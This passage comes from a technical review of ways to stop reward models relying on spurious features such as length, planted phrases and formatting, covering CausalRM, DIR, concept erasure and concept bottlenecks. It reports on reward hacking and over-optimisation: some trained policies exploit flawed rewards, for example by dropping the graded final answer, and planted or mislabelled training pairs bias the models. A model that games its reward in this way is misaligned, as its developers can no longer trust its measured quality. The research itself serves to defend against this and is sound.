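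$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(z^c)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}(z^{nc})-\lambda_4\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms penalise each part for differing from random noise, and therefore for carrying information. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts together to reproduce $h$, which encourages the encoder to put information dropped from one part into the other. An adversary is trained to predict the annotators' preference from $z^{nc}$, and a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to prevent this.

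That adversary has an odd target, because it pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, where length is supposed to go. In the 80:20 data, length alone predicts 80% of preferences, so an adversary that found length in $z^{nc}$ would succeed, and the encoder would learn to remove it. The reconstruction loss would then favour storing length in $z^c$, and so would the preference loss, because length helps predict preferences. Only the penalty on information in $z^c$ discourages this, and it applies to correctness as much as to length. A spurious feature that did not predict preferences could stay in $z^{nc}$, but it would do little harm anyway.

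Yang and colleagues also prove that a learned representation can recover the true causal factors up to a reversible transformation. They assume that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently, and that the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them. The second assumption already includes much of the invariance that the method is meant to produce. CausalRM trains on one preference dataset without environment labels, and none of its five losses enforces the second assumption.

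Even so, removing the adversary made the model clearly worse. The mathematics columns below show accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For the last two columns, the team put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in training. In testing, they added it to both chosen and rejected answers with a probability of 30%. This measures reliance on a fixed phrase. The team describes it as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase does not agree with anything the user said.

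| Reward model | Mathematics, same sources | Mathematics, new sources | Planted phrase, same source | Planted phrase, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Without the adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| Without reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| Without the split into two parts | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
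| Without either KL term | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Splitting the representation achieves little by itself, since a model with the split but no adversary does about as well as one without the split. Compression seems to matter more. On the planted phrase with data from the same source, a single compressed representation provides 7.6 points of CausalRM's 11.4-point advantage over the ordinary model, and the split and the adversary together provide the rest.

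That division is uncertain, because the row without the split has exactly the same scores as InfoRM, a separate, earlier baseline that compresses the representation without splitting it. The team ran InfoRM with a compression weight of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's 0.001, and found that CausalRM's accuracy began to suffer at 0.01. If the two rows come from the same run, the comparison changes the amount of compression as well as the split.

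The adversary may help by strengthening the intended feature, correctness. Correctness also predicts preferences, so the adversary removes it from $z^{nc}$ and concentrates it in $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. As in the 80:20 example, a more reliable correctness cue can outweigh length even if length is still present.

An experiment that edited final answers is consistent with this interpretation. When the team replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. When they corrected the final answer in wrong solutions, CausalRM's reward rose in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary model.

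The evidence on length is also compatible with it. Yang and colleagues grouped solutions by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.13 without the adversary. ODIN and the distribution-matching penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, both of which had length labels, reached 0.12 and 0.09. But the test used only chosen solutions, which in this dataset are the correct ones. A reward model that is good at recognising correctness gives correct solutions similar scores at every length, so the small variation could come from better recognition of correctness as easily as from the removal of length. Padding a solution and rescoring it would distinguish the two explanations.

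### Similar accuracy, very different policies

The team also trained policies on math problems with PPO and checked the final answers. One method they compared was GoalRM, which trains the representation to separate promising from unpromising responses. The table covers problems from new sources.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | n/a | 80.0% |
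| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was only half a point less accurate than the ordinary model on fixed pairs, but its policy's solve rate was 33 points lower. GoalRM was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary model, yet it produced a much better policy. Within this range, accuracy on fixed pairs barely predicts what the policy will do.

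Yang and colleagues attributed InfoRM's collapse largely to format. As training went on, its policy often stopped early or left out the boxed final answer that the grading program needed, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect answers the program could not read rather than faulty reasoning. The reward model still failed to discourage this behavior. When the team altered final answers, InfoRM's reward moved in the right direction in fewer than 30% of cases, so a policy would gain little reward by giving a final answer. Heavy compression may have discarded the final answer, a small but decisive part of each solution. Comparing pairs of complete solutions could not reveal this flaw because both solutions had a final answer.

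In open-ended dialogue, an AI judge preferred CausalRM's policy on 51.3% of prompts from new sources and the ordinary policy on 16.1%, with ties on the rest. Two other AI judges gave similar results. CausalRM's policy beat GoalRM's by a smaller margin, winning on 31.6% of prompts and losing on 17.8%.

### Matching reward distributions

A developer who has labels for the spurious feature can train against it directly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* by Wang and colleagues proposes a penalty based on counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's score should stay the same if only the spurious feature changes. Training for this directly would require versions of each answer that differ only in that feature, but cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words, for example, usually removes some content. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize statistical dependence between the reward and the feature.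 They note that independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient.

In practice they sort responses into bins, for instance by length, and add the differences between the bins' reward distributions to the loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and MMD is the measure of difference that Makar and colleagues use. The unconditional version applies the penalty to all responses pooled together, while the conditional version applies it separately to chosen and rejected responses.

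That choice determines whether the penalty discourages the reward model from rewarding correctness. Suppose a phrase opens the correct answer in 80% of pairs and the wrong one in 20%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.8 for answers with the phrase and 0.2 for answers without it. The unconditional penalty penalizes this gap, even though the reward doesn't depend on the phrase. Among chosen answers, which are all correct, the average reward is 1 with or without the phrase, so the conditional penalty has no gap to penalize.

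The experiment with "Yes, you are right." is consistent with this argument. The share of prompts for which every sampled response contained the phrase fell from 92.67% to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty, and to 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

Results from a second experiment were less consistent. Wang and colleagues trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative on data in which every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food. Each cell below gives accuracy on test reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts. The number in brackets is the average size of the bias, meaning how far mentioning the concept shifts predictions towards one label.

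| Reviews | No penalty | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 70.1% (13.9) | 97.7% (3.8) | 98.6% (0.6) |
| Films (IMDB) | 73.9% (18.2) | 88.0% (11.7) | 57.6% (6.2) |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 67.0% (9.9) | 65.3% (2.3) | 82.4% (1.8) |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias on all three datasets, but on film reviews it also reduced accuracy by 16 points. A low bias score means much less when accuracy is close to 50%, because a policy that barely distinguishes good reviews from bad ones has little room to be biased. Wang and colleagues leave explaining the difference between the two versions to future work.

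### Penalising information about the feature

DIR, the method from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, uses mutual information instead of a distance between distributions. The predicted preference is computed only from the network's representations of the two responses, so it cannot contain more information about the spurious feature than they do. DIR therefore penalises an estimated upper bound on the information the representations contain about that feature.

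For each pair, a small classifier $q$ receives $\Delta h$, the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. It predicts a label $b$, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one. Over a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

$$\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the classifier predicts the pair's own label, and the second measures how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. If the labels split evenly and the classifier gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to lower the sum of the penalty and the preference loss. Apart from this alternation, the method is close to the adversarial game.

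In theory, requiring independence from length could also remove some information about correctness. DIR is milder in practice because it orders each pair by preference. In the 80:20 data, the chosen answer is always the correct one, so the difference in correctness is the same in every pair and can't be used to predict which answer is longer. The penalty can therefore remove length and keep correctness, for the same reason that the conditional version of the distribution penalty can.

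When there is no overlap and the chosen answer is longer in every pair, all the labels $b$ are identical, and the two logarithms in the formula cancel whatever the network does. The penalty is then zero even when the reward depends entirely on length.

Li and colleagues trained an 8B reward model on 80,000 Skywork pairs, in which chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 vs. 707 tokens). On RM-Bench, the ordinary model's reward still had a correlation of 0.53 with length. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.47, the lowest among the methods they compared but far from zero.

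Changing the weight on the penalty had a larger effect. At the standard weight of 1, DIR picked the better answer in 47.9% of hard pairs, where that answer is the concise one, and in 88.9% of easy pairs, where it is the detailed one. Raising the weight to 10 changed these figures to 64.4% and 74.9%. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped substantially, so which weight is better depends on the benchmark.

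Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DIR's reward, and it averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The average was 63.3% with a popular open reward model from Skywork and 61.4% with a plain length penalty. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, answers averaged 679 tokens with DIR and 722 with the prompt-dependent correction of Bu and colleagues.

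To test features other than length, the team planted cues in the training data. In the harshest version of one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared in 80% of pairs, usually in the chosen answer. When the team then added the phrase to rejected test answers, the ordinary model's accuracy was 79.7%, InfoRM's 84.0% and DIR's 86.2%.

In a test of formatting, about 2% of training pairs were deliberately mislabelled to rate a bold or list-formatted answer above a plain one. These pairs made the ordinary model prefer bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR brought both close to the ideal of 50% (51.2% and 52.0%). Deleting the mislabelled pairs did so too (49.0% and 52.5%), but that model was less accurate on RewardBench, and outside an experiment nobody knows which pairs to delete.

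Penalising two features at once controlled each slightly less well than penalising it alone. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, a penalty for the phrase alone raised accuracy on the altered answers from 82.6% to 88.6%, while penalties for both the phrase and length raised it to only 84.4%. The correlation with length fell from 0.48 to 0.42 with the length penalty alone and to 0.44 with both penalties. Accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both penalties, at 70.0%, compared with 67.3% for the ordinary model.

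### A defeated adversary can leave the feature behind

All these training schemes measure success by the accuracy of the adversary they train against. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that this can be misleading. They trained text classifiers with an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes, until its accuracy on held-out data was no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the resulting representations then recovered the attributes with substantially higher accuracy. The pattern held across several tasks, attributes and datasets. Even after trying several ways to strengthen the adversary, they advised against relying on adversarial training to make a representation insensitive to an attribute.

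In the single-number example, this happens because the encoder changes how it stores the feature faster than the adversary can follow. An adversary may also be too simple to detect the feature in its new form. DIR addresses the speed problem by giving its classifier a learning rate 500 times that of the reward model and updating it before each change to the reward model. This keeps the classifier up to date, but the information estimate still depends on what the classifier can detect. A larger network might find length in $\Delta h$ even if a two-layer network cannot.

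Adversarial removal was supposed to improve on ODIN by preventing any head from using length. If a probe can still recover length, the removal has failed, although this does not prove that the reward uses length.

The opposite failure is removing too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examines methods that delete whatever a probe relies on, and reports that a probe gave weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour learning only the concept's own. In the 80:20 data, a probe that detects length imperfectly gains accuracy by also using correctness, because the correct answer is usually the longer one. Deleting what the probe uses then deletes some information about correctness as well.

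### What exact erasure guarantees

If the adversary is restricted to linear predictors, it is possible to prove that it can't recover the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one method with this restriction, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor and a linear transformation of limited rank. The paper also gives the condition behind LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which needs no game. Linear erasure is perfect when the edited representation has zero covariance with the concept, which means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the representation.

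*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that meets this condition. If the label $z$ is known for every example, the formula is

$$h' = h-\Sigma_{hz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z-\mathbb E[z])$$

where $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between representation and label, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the label's own variance. The edit subtracts whatever a linear regression on the label can predict. The standard version of LEACE needs labels only while fitting the edit, and afterwards works on unlabelled text.

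To see how much this guarantee covers in the 80:20 data, let $h$ consist of correctness $t$ and length $s$, each 0 or 1. Their covariance is 0.15 and the variance of $s$ is 0.25, so erasing length replaces $s$ with a constant and $t$ with $t-0.6(s-0.5)$.

| Answer | Share of answers | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 40% | 0.7 |
| Wrong, long | 10% | −0.3 |
| Correct, short | 10% | 1.3 |
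| Wrong, short | 40% | 0.3 |

Long and short answers both average 0.5, so the guarantee holds. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear classifier can recover the length of every answer from them. If LEACE were applied to a middle layer, the later layers could still recover length this way.

Even at the last layer, where the reward is linear in $h$, zero covariance does not make the reward neutral. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, points out that a linear score can still be informative about ranking when group averages are equal. In this example, a random long answer scores higher than a random short one 64% of the time. LEACE reaches ODIN's target exactly but has the same faults, because the erased score is the same combination, $t-0.6s$, that satisfied ODIN's correlation loss while penalising length.

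*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also covers SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. SPLINCE would not help here, because $t-0.6s$ and its rescalings are the only combinations of the two numbers that are uncorrelated with length.

A more promising alternative in the same paper applies the constraint separately within each value of the task label. In the example, the reward must have zero covariance with length among correct answers and also among wrong ones. Correctness is constant within each group, so the intended reward, $t$, meets this requirement. It is the only combination that does, and $t-0.6s$ fails because it varies with length in both groups.

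This solution needs labels for both the intended feature and the spurious one. Wang and colleagues' conditional penalty and DIR's ordered pairs avoid the extra labels by grouping answers according to whether annotators chose them. That works in the 80:20 data because the annotators always chose the correct answer. If annotators favour length itself, the chosen short answers will be better on average than the chosen long ones, so a penalty that equalises the two groups' scores would add a bonus for length.

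## Does forcing the reward through named concepts keep spurious features out?

ODIN and adversarial removal let the reward use anything except a feature the developer has chosen to exclude. A concept bottleneck instead computes the reward only from a list of named concept scores. If length is not on the list, the reward should not be able to depend on it, even if nobody suspected that length was a problem. The developer needs labels for the intended features but, in principle, none for the spurious ones.

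### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a bottleneck by giving one of its layers exactly one unit per concept. The part before that layer, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input $x$. The part after it, $f$, computes the final prediction from those concepts alone:

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

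In a reward model, $x$ is the prompt and response, and $f$ could be as simple as 0.7 times correctness plus 0.3 times clarity. Koh and colleagues worked with images. Their two tasks were to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings.

They compared three ways of training the two parts:

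- *Independent training* fits $f$ to the human concept labels, fits $g$ to predict those labels, and connects the two only afterwards.
- *Sequential training* fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to $g$'s predictions.
- *Joint training* fits both at once by minimising $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}$.

With a small $\lambda$, joint training lets the concept scores drift away from their labels wherever that improves the final prediction.

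The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. The typical error was 0.418 grades with joint or sequential training, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. In a bottleneck, overwriting a concept score changes whatever $f$ computes from it, so researchers can test the effect of correcting a concept. They cannot do this with an auxiliary head, because the reward does not depend on its prediction. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted signs with the true values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

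### Birds on swapped backgrounds

To test robustness, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead. The table compares error rates from this experiment with those of separate models trained and tested on ordinary photographs.

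| Model | Error, ordinary photographs | Error, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did worse on ordinary photographs. After the background swap, they did 13 to 15 points better but still misidentified about half the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to species sharing attributes. Many species have black wings, for example, so black wings appeared in front of many backgrounds, and a given background was a weaker cue for any one attribute than for the species.

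The networks still used the background as a cue, getting about 7% of attributes wrong after the swap, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels. In the training images, a network could therefore use the background to predict the species and, from that, all 112 attributes.

By the same reasoning, a bottleneck would not change the reward model in the 80:20 example. The annotators choose purely by correctness, so a head trained to predict which answer is correct has the same targets as one trained to predict which answer won, and it gives length the same weight of 1.39. Suppose instead that the developer collects correctness labels on other responses, where the longer answer is correct only 60% of the time. The best weight on length falls to $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The correctness cue, with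 its weight of 1.10, then decides every comparison, and accuracy is 75% on both the original and the reversed data. The gain comes from the weaker correlation between length and correctness in the concept labels, and the bottleneck passes that gain on to the reward. Koh and colleagues likewise did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Length in the second decimal

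Even an accurate concept predictor can let information about length into the reward, which is called leakage. Suppose that a short answer and a long one are equally helpful, and that their predicted scores for "helpful" are 0.71 and 0.74. A reader would take both answers to be fairly helpful, but the difference in the second decimal reflects length. If the reward is ten times the score, the long answer leads by 0.3 points and wins whenever the two are otherwise equal. For a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$, that lead multiplies the long answer's relative probability by about 20.

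Joint training encourages leakage because leaking can lower the preference loss far more than it raises the concept loss. Suppose the network's best estimate is that 72.5% of answers are helpful, whether short or long. Predicting 0.725 for all of them gives the lowest possible concept loss, 0.588. Predicting 0.71 for short answers and 0.74 for long ones raises that loss by only 0.0006. But if the longer answer wins 80% of otherwise equal pairs, its resulting 0.3-point lead in reward lowers the preference loss on those pairs from 0.69 to 0.61.

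Scores can also carry information in combination. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts cannot distinguish them. But if the network scores fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, the next layer can identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

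They measured the extent of this on the bird photographs. The second column below counts an image only if the network got all 112 attributes right. "Soft" models pass on the predicted scores, and "hard" models pass on only a yes or no for each attribute.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
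| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each attribute predicted in light of the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the second row named the species correctly in four out of five images but almost never described the bird correctly. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted attributes with true ones, the jointly trained soft models became less accurate, because the replacement erased the hidden information. A reward model has the same problem if it predicts preferences worse when given the correct concept values.

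Sequential training removes the incentive to leak, since $g$ never sees the task, but leakage can still occur. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using only images of other digits, so the right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. It reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true labels would have allowed only 50%.

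The probabilities should all have been zero, but they varied with each image's distance from the network's decision boundary. This variation correlated (−0.72 and −0.67) with the main way the digits differ from one another, which is a good predictor of whether a digit is odd. Randomly defined concepts also leaked information, and using more of them leaked more. Adding concepts to a reward model to cover more of what people value therefore also adds channels through which other information can leak.

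High concept accuracy does not keep spurious features out. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for the parts of an image that determined each predicted concept and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the general point that training a unit to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other things.

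### Cures for leakage, and ways to measure it

The obvious fix is to pass on only hard concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. A soft bottleneck still classified the data accurately, while a hard one dropped to about 50%, as it should. In the bird experiment of Havasi and colleagues, species accuracy was about three points lower with hard concepts than with the best soft model. Letting the network account for correlations between attributes recovered most of that loss.

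For a reward model, the protection is weaker than these results suggest. Suppose length adds 0.03 to a score and scores are rounded to one decimal. Raising 0.71 to 0.74 changes nothing, because both round to 0.7, but raising 0.73 to 0.76 changes the rounded score from 0.7 to 0.8. If scores are spread evenly over the scale, 30% of answers move up by 0.1, so the average bonus is still 0.03. Rounding removes information encoded in the later decimals, but it does not stop $g$ from treating length as evidence of helpfulness. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of random hard concepts captured more about the data than one would expect.

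In independent training, $f$ learns from human labels, so it cannot learn a code in $g$'s predictions, and any length information in those predictions enters the reward only at the concept's ordinary weight. However, $f$ trains on true values and then receives imperfect predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) favors sequential training as a compromise that avoids this mismatch and reduces leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated with one another. They could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. ODIN's quality head can still depend on length for the same reason.

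Several groups have proposed ways to measure leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the soft scores $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ once the hard concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. The digit experiment would score $0.69-0.50=0.19$. This measure sets negative values to zero, so it can miss leakage in a weak model. For example, if the true concepts allow 75% accuracy and a model reaches 70% with the help of leaked length, its measured leakage is zero.

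*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning, but neither formula distinguishes shortcuts from other extra information. If a score for "clear" also contains information about the answer's tone, and people care about tone, both formulas count that information just as they count information about length. A developer worried about length could check for it more specifically by comparing the concept scores of long and short answers that have the same concept label. Like any check against labels, this would miss a length bias in the labels themselves.

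### Reward models with a bottleneck

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model on this plan. Its reward is a weighted sum of $K$ concept scores:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

A separate network computes the weights $w_k$ from the prompt alone, so clarity can count for more in an explanation than in a poem. Each concept score is a normal distribution with a predicted mean and a predicted variance, which represents uncertainty. The difference between two responses' scores on a concept is also normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of the two variances.

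The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and decided which was better on each concept. Laguna and colleagues then trained the concept scores and the preference prediction jointly, with equal weight.

Having people supply ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so the method chooses which labels to request. It estimates the expected information gain of each possible label, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.) Suppose two plausible versions of the model give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the first response is clearer. Their average is 0.5, which has an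 entropy of 1 bit, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is zero because they make the same prediction. Requesting the labels with the most uncertain averaged predictions would treat these two cases alike.

Laguna and colleagues raised concept accuracy faster when they chose labels by information gain than when they chose them at random or by variance. Preference accuracy stayed about the same with all three methods, so better concept predictions did not produce better preference predictions. They measured only these two accuracies, and did not plant a spurious feature, change a correlation between training and test, or optimise a policy against the reward.

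For any one prompt, the reward is a weighted sum of concept scores, so a code like the one for cats and dogs would need large weights of opposite sign on two similar concepts, which an inspection could catch. But joint training with soft scores is the setup most prone to leakage, and the model could raise several scores slightly whenever an answer is long, without needing unusual weights. The labels also specify only which response should score higher on a concept, so the size of the gap is loosely constrained. Verbosity is itself one of the ten concepts, so the reward can also depend on length directly, though that dependence would be visible.

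ArmoRM, a widely used reward model from 2024, has a similar structure. A linear layer on a language model's internal representation predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to assign each rating a non-negative weight, and the reward is the weighted sum. The gating network learns from preference pairs after the rating layer is fixed, so this is a form of sequential training.

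Before the weighting, ArmoRM corrects each rating for verbosity:

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Its developers chose each constant $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with predicted verbosity on a reference dataset. This correction has the same target as ODIN but is applied after training, and it too can penalise length that no annotator objected to. It is also only guaranteed to hold on the reference data, and only for whatever the verbosity rating measures, which may not match its name. SMORM's verbosity head, for example, scored concise answers above detailed ones.

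Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM because its concepts partly overlap, its labels come unevenly from different datasets, and its underlying language model had already trained on the same preference data. The last point matters for leakage because a representation shaped by preferences may already mix length with quality before any rating head uses it. They also object that nobody evaluated the individual concepts. A sound evaluation would take pairs of responses whose human ratings differ on one attribute and match on the others, and check that only that attribute's head changes its score. Such pairs are scarce for helpfulness and correctness, the two ratings that matter most, because they are highly correlated in HelpSteer2.

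Compositional preference models, which Go, Korbak and colleagues introduced in 2024, use an existing language model as the concept predictor. They prompt it to rate each response on about a dozen features, such as factuality and readability, and fit a logistic regression from those ratings to the preferences. The preference data can change only the regression weights, so the ratings cannot shift to favour long responses just because the preference data does. However, the language model may already rate long responses more highly.

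Go and colleagues tested this design under optimisation. They used an existing preference model as the gold reward, trained proxy reward models on its choices, and used the proxies to select responses by best-of-$n$. The gap between proxy and gold reward widened as $n$ grew, but less for the compositional model than for an ordinary one. This is direct evidence that a bottleneck can reduce over-optimisation, although the gold reward and the proxies may share errors, as they may in SMORM's tests.

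### When the list is incomplete

A bottleneck is meant to use only the concepts on its list, and no list covers everything that makes an answer good. Mahinpei and colleagues constructed a case with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were true. They supervised only two of the concepts. With the true values of those two, a network could reach an area under the ROC curve of 0.875. A jointly trained soft bottleneck reached 0.999 because its scores for the two supervised concepts also encoded the third. Adding an extra, unlabelled slot did not solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably capture the missing concept.

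In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from such results, arguing that some leakage is "benign" because concept sets are almost always incomplete and a model without leakage has to give up accuracy. The paper proposes allowing leakage but training the model to also predict well when someone replaces all its concept scores with true values. That would prevent the collapse that Havasi and colleagues observed.

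The argument is persuasive for a bird classifier used on the same kinds of photographs it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks. We cannot set them aside for a reward model, because the bottleneck was meant to keep shortcuts out. When concepts are missing, leakage lets the model use whatever else predicts preference, and the training data do not show whether that is tone, tact or length.

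An alternative is to give the missing information its own channel. Havasi and colleagues add unlabelled yes-or-no variables next to hard concepts and use a completeness score to estimate how much the model needs them. The score, $C = I(y;c)/I(y;c,x)$, is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts provide. A score of 1 means that the concepts suffice. A reward model with a score of 0.6 would get 40% of its information about preferences from outside the named concepts. The score is useful for auditing but doesn't limit what enters through the extra channel.

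Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, try to set that limit. They distinguish known concepts $C$, useful unknown concepts $U$ and a shortcut $S$ that the developer has neither named nor labelled. Take the case $Y = C+U$, where $C$ and $S$ are identical throughout the training data. Every prediction of the form

$$\hat Y=(1-t)\,C+U+t\,S$$

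fits perfectly, whatever the value of $t$. The usual preference for small weights selects $t=0.5$, which fails when $S$ comes apart from $C$. A bottleneck on $C$ alone avoids $S$ but loses $U$.

Their better method gives the model both the concept scores and an ordinary learned representation, and penalises weights on the second more heavily. With $\theta_c$ for the weights on the concepts and $\theta_x$ for the rest, the penalty is

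$$J=\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1+\sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2+\lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}$$

In the example, $J$ is 2.41 at $t=0$, 3.08 at $t=0.5$ and 4 at $t=1$, so the penalty selects the solution that ignores the shortcut. The weight on $U$ remains because removing it would make the predictions worse. Wang and colleagues use the strongest penalty that does not significantly reduce accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.

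They tested the method on the bird photographs by adding more visual noise to images of some species than others. The biased test images have the same pattern of noise, and the clean ones have none.

| Model | Accuracy, biased images | Accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no special penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
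| Concepts and image, with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The bottleneck does not rely on the noise but loses about four points on the biased images. Adding an unrestricted second channel recovers those points but also lets the model use part of the shortcut again. With the penalty, the model does well on both. On chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the shortcut, the same method was consistently better than the alternatives, but every model got worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed.

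This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the concept scores don't respond to the shortcut. When Wang and colleagues learned the concepts from heavily biased data, the method's advantage disappeared. The second is that the shortcut adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known, and this is the bigger problem for reward models. If annotators choose some answers because they are long, length predicts preferences even after accounting for every intended quality. The method would then treat length as a useful unknown concept. A penalty strong enough to remove it would reduce accuracy on held-out preferences, so the rule for setting the penalty would reject it. The method can therefore remove features that merely correlate with quality, but not those that annotators actually prefer.

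Another response to incompleteness is to write a new list of criteria for every prompt. In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) have a language model generate criteria for the request, such as depth of analysis for an essay on Napoleon, then score the response on each criterion and add up the weighted scores. They also trained smaller models to imitate both steps. CARMO improved accuracy on RewardBench by 2.1% without task-specific training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on CARMO-generated preferences had a win rate of 21.1%, or 22.5% after correction for length, so its wins did not come from writing longer responses.

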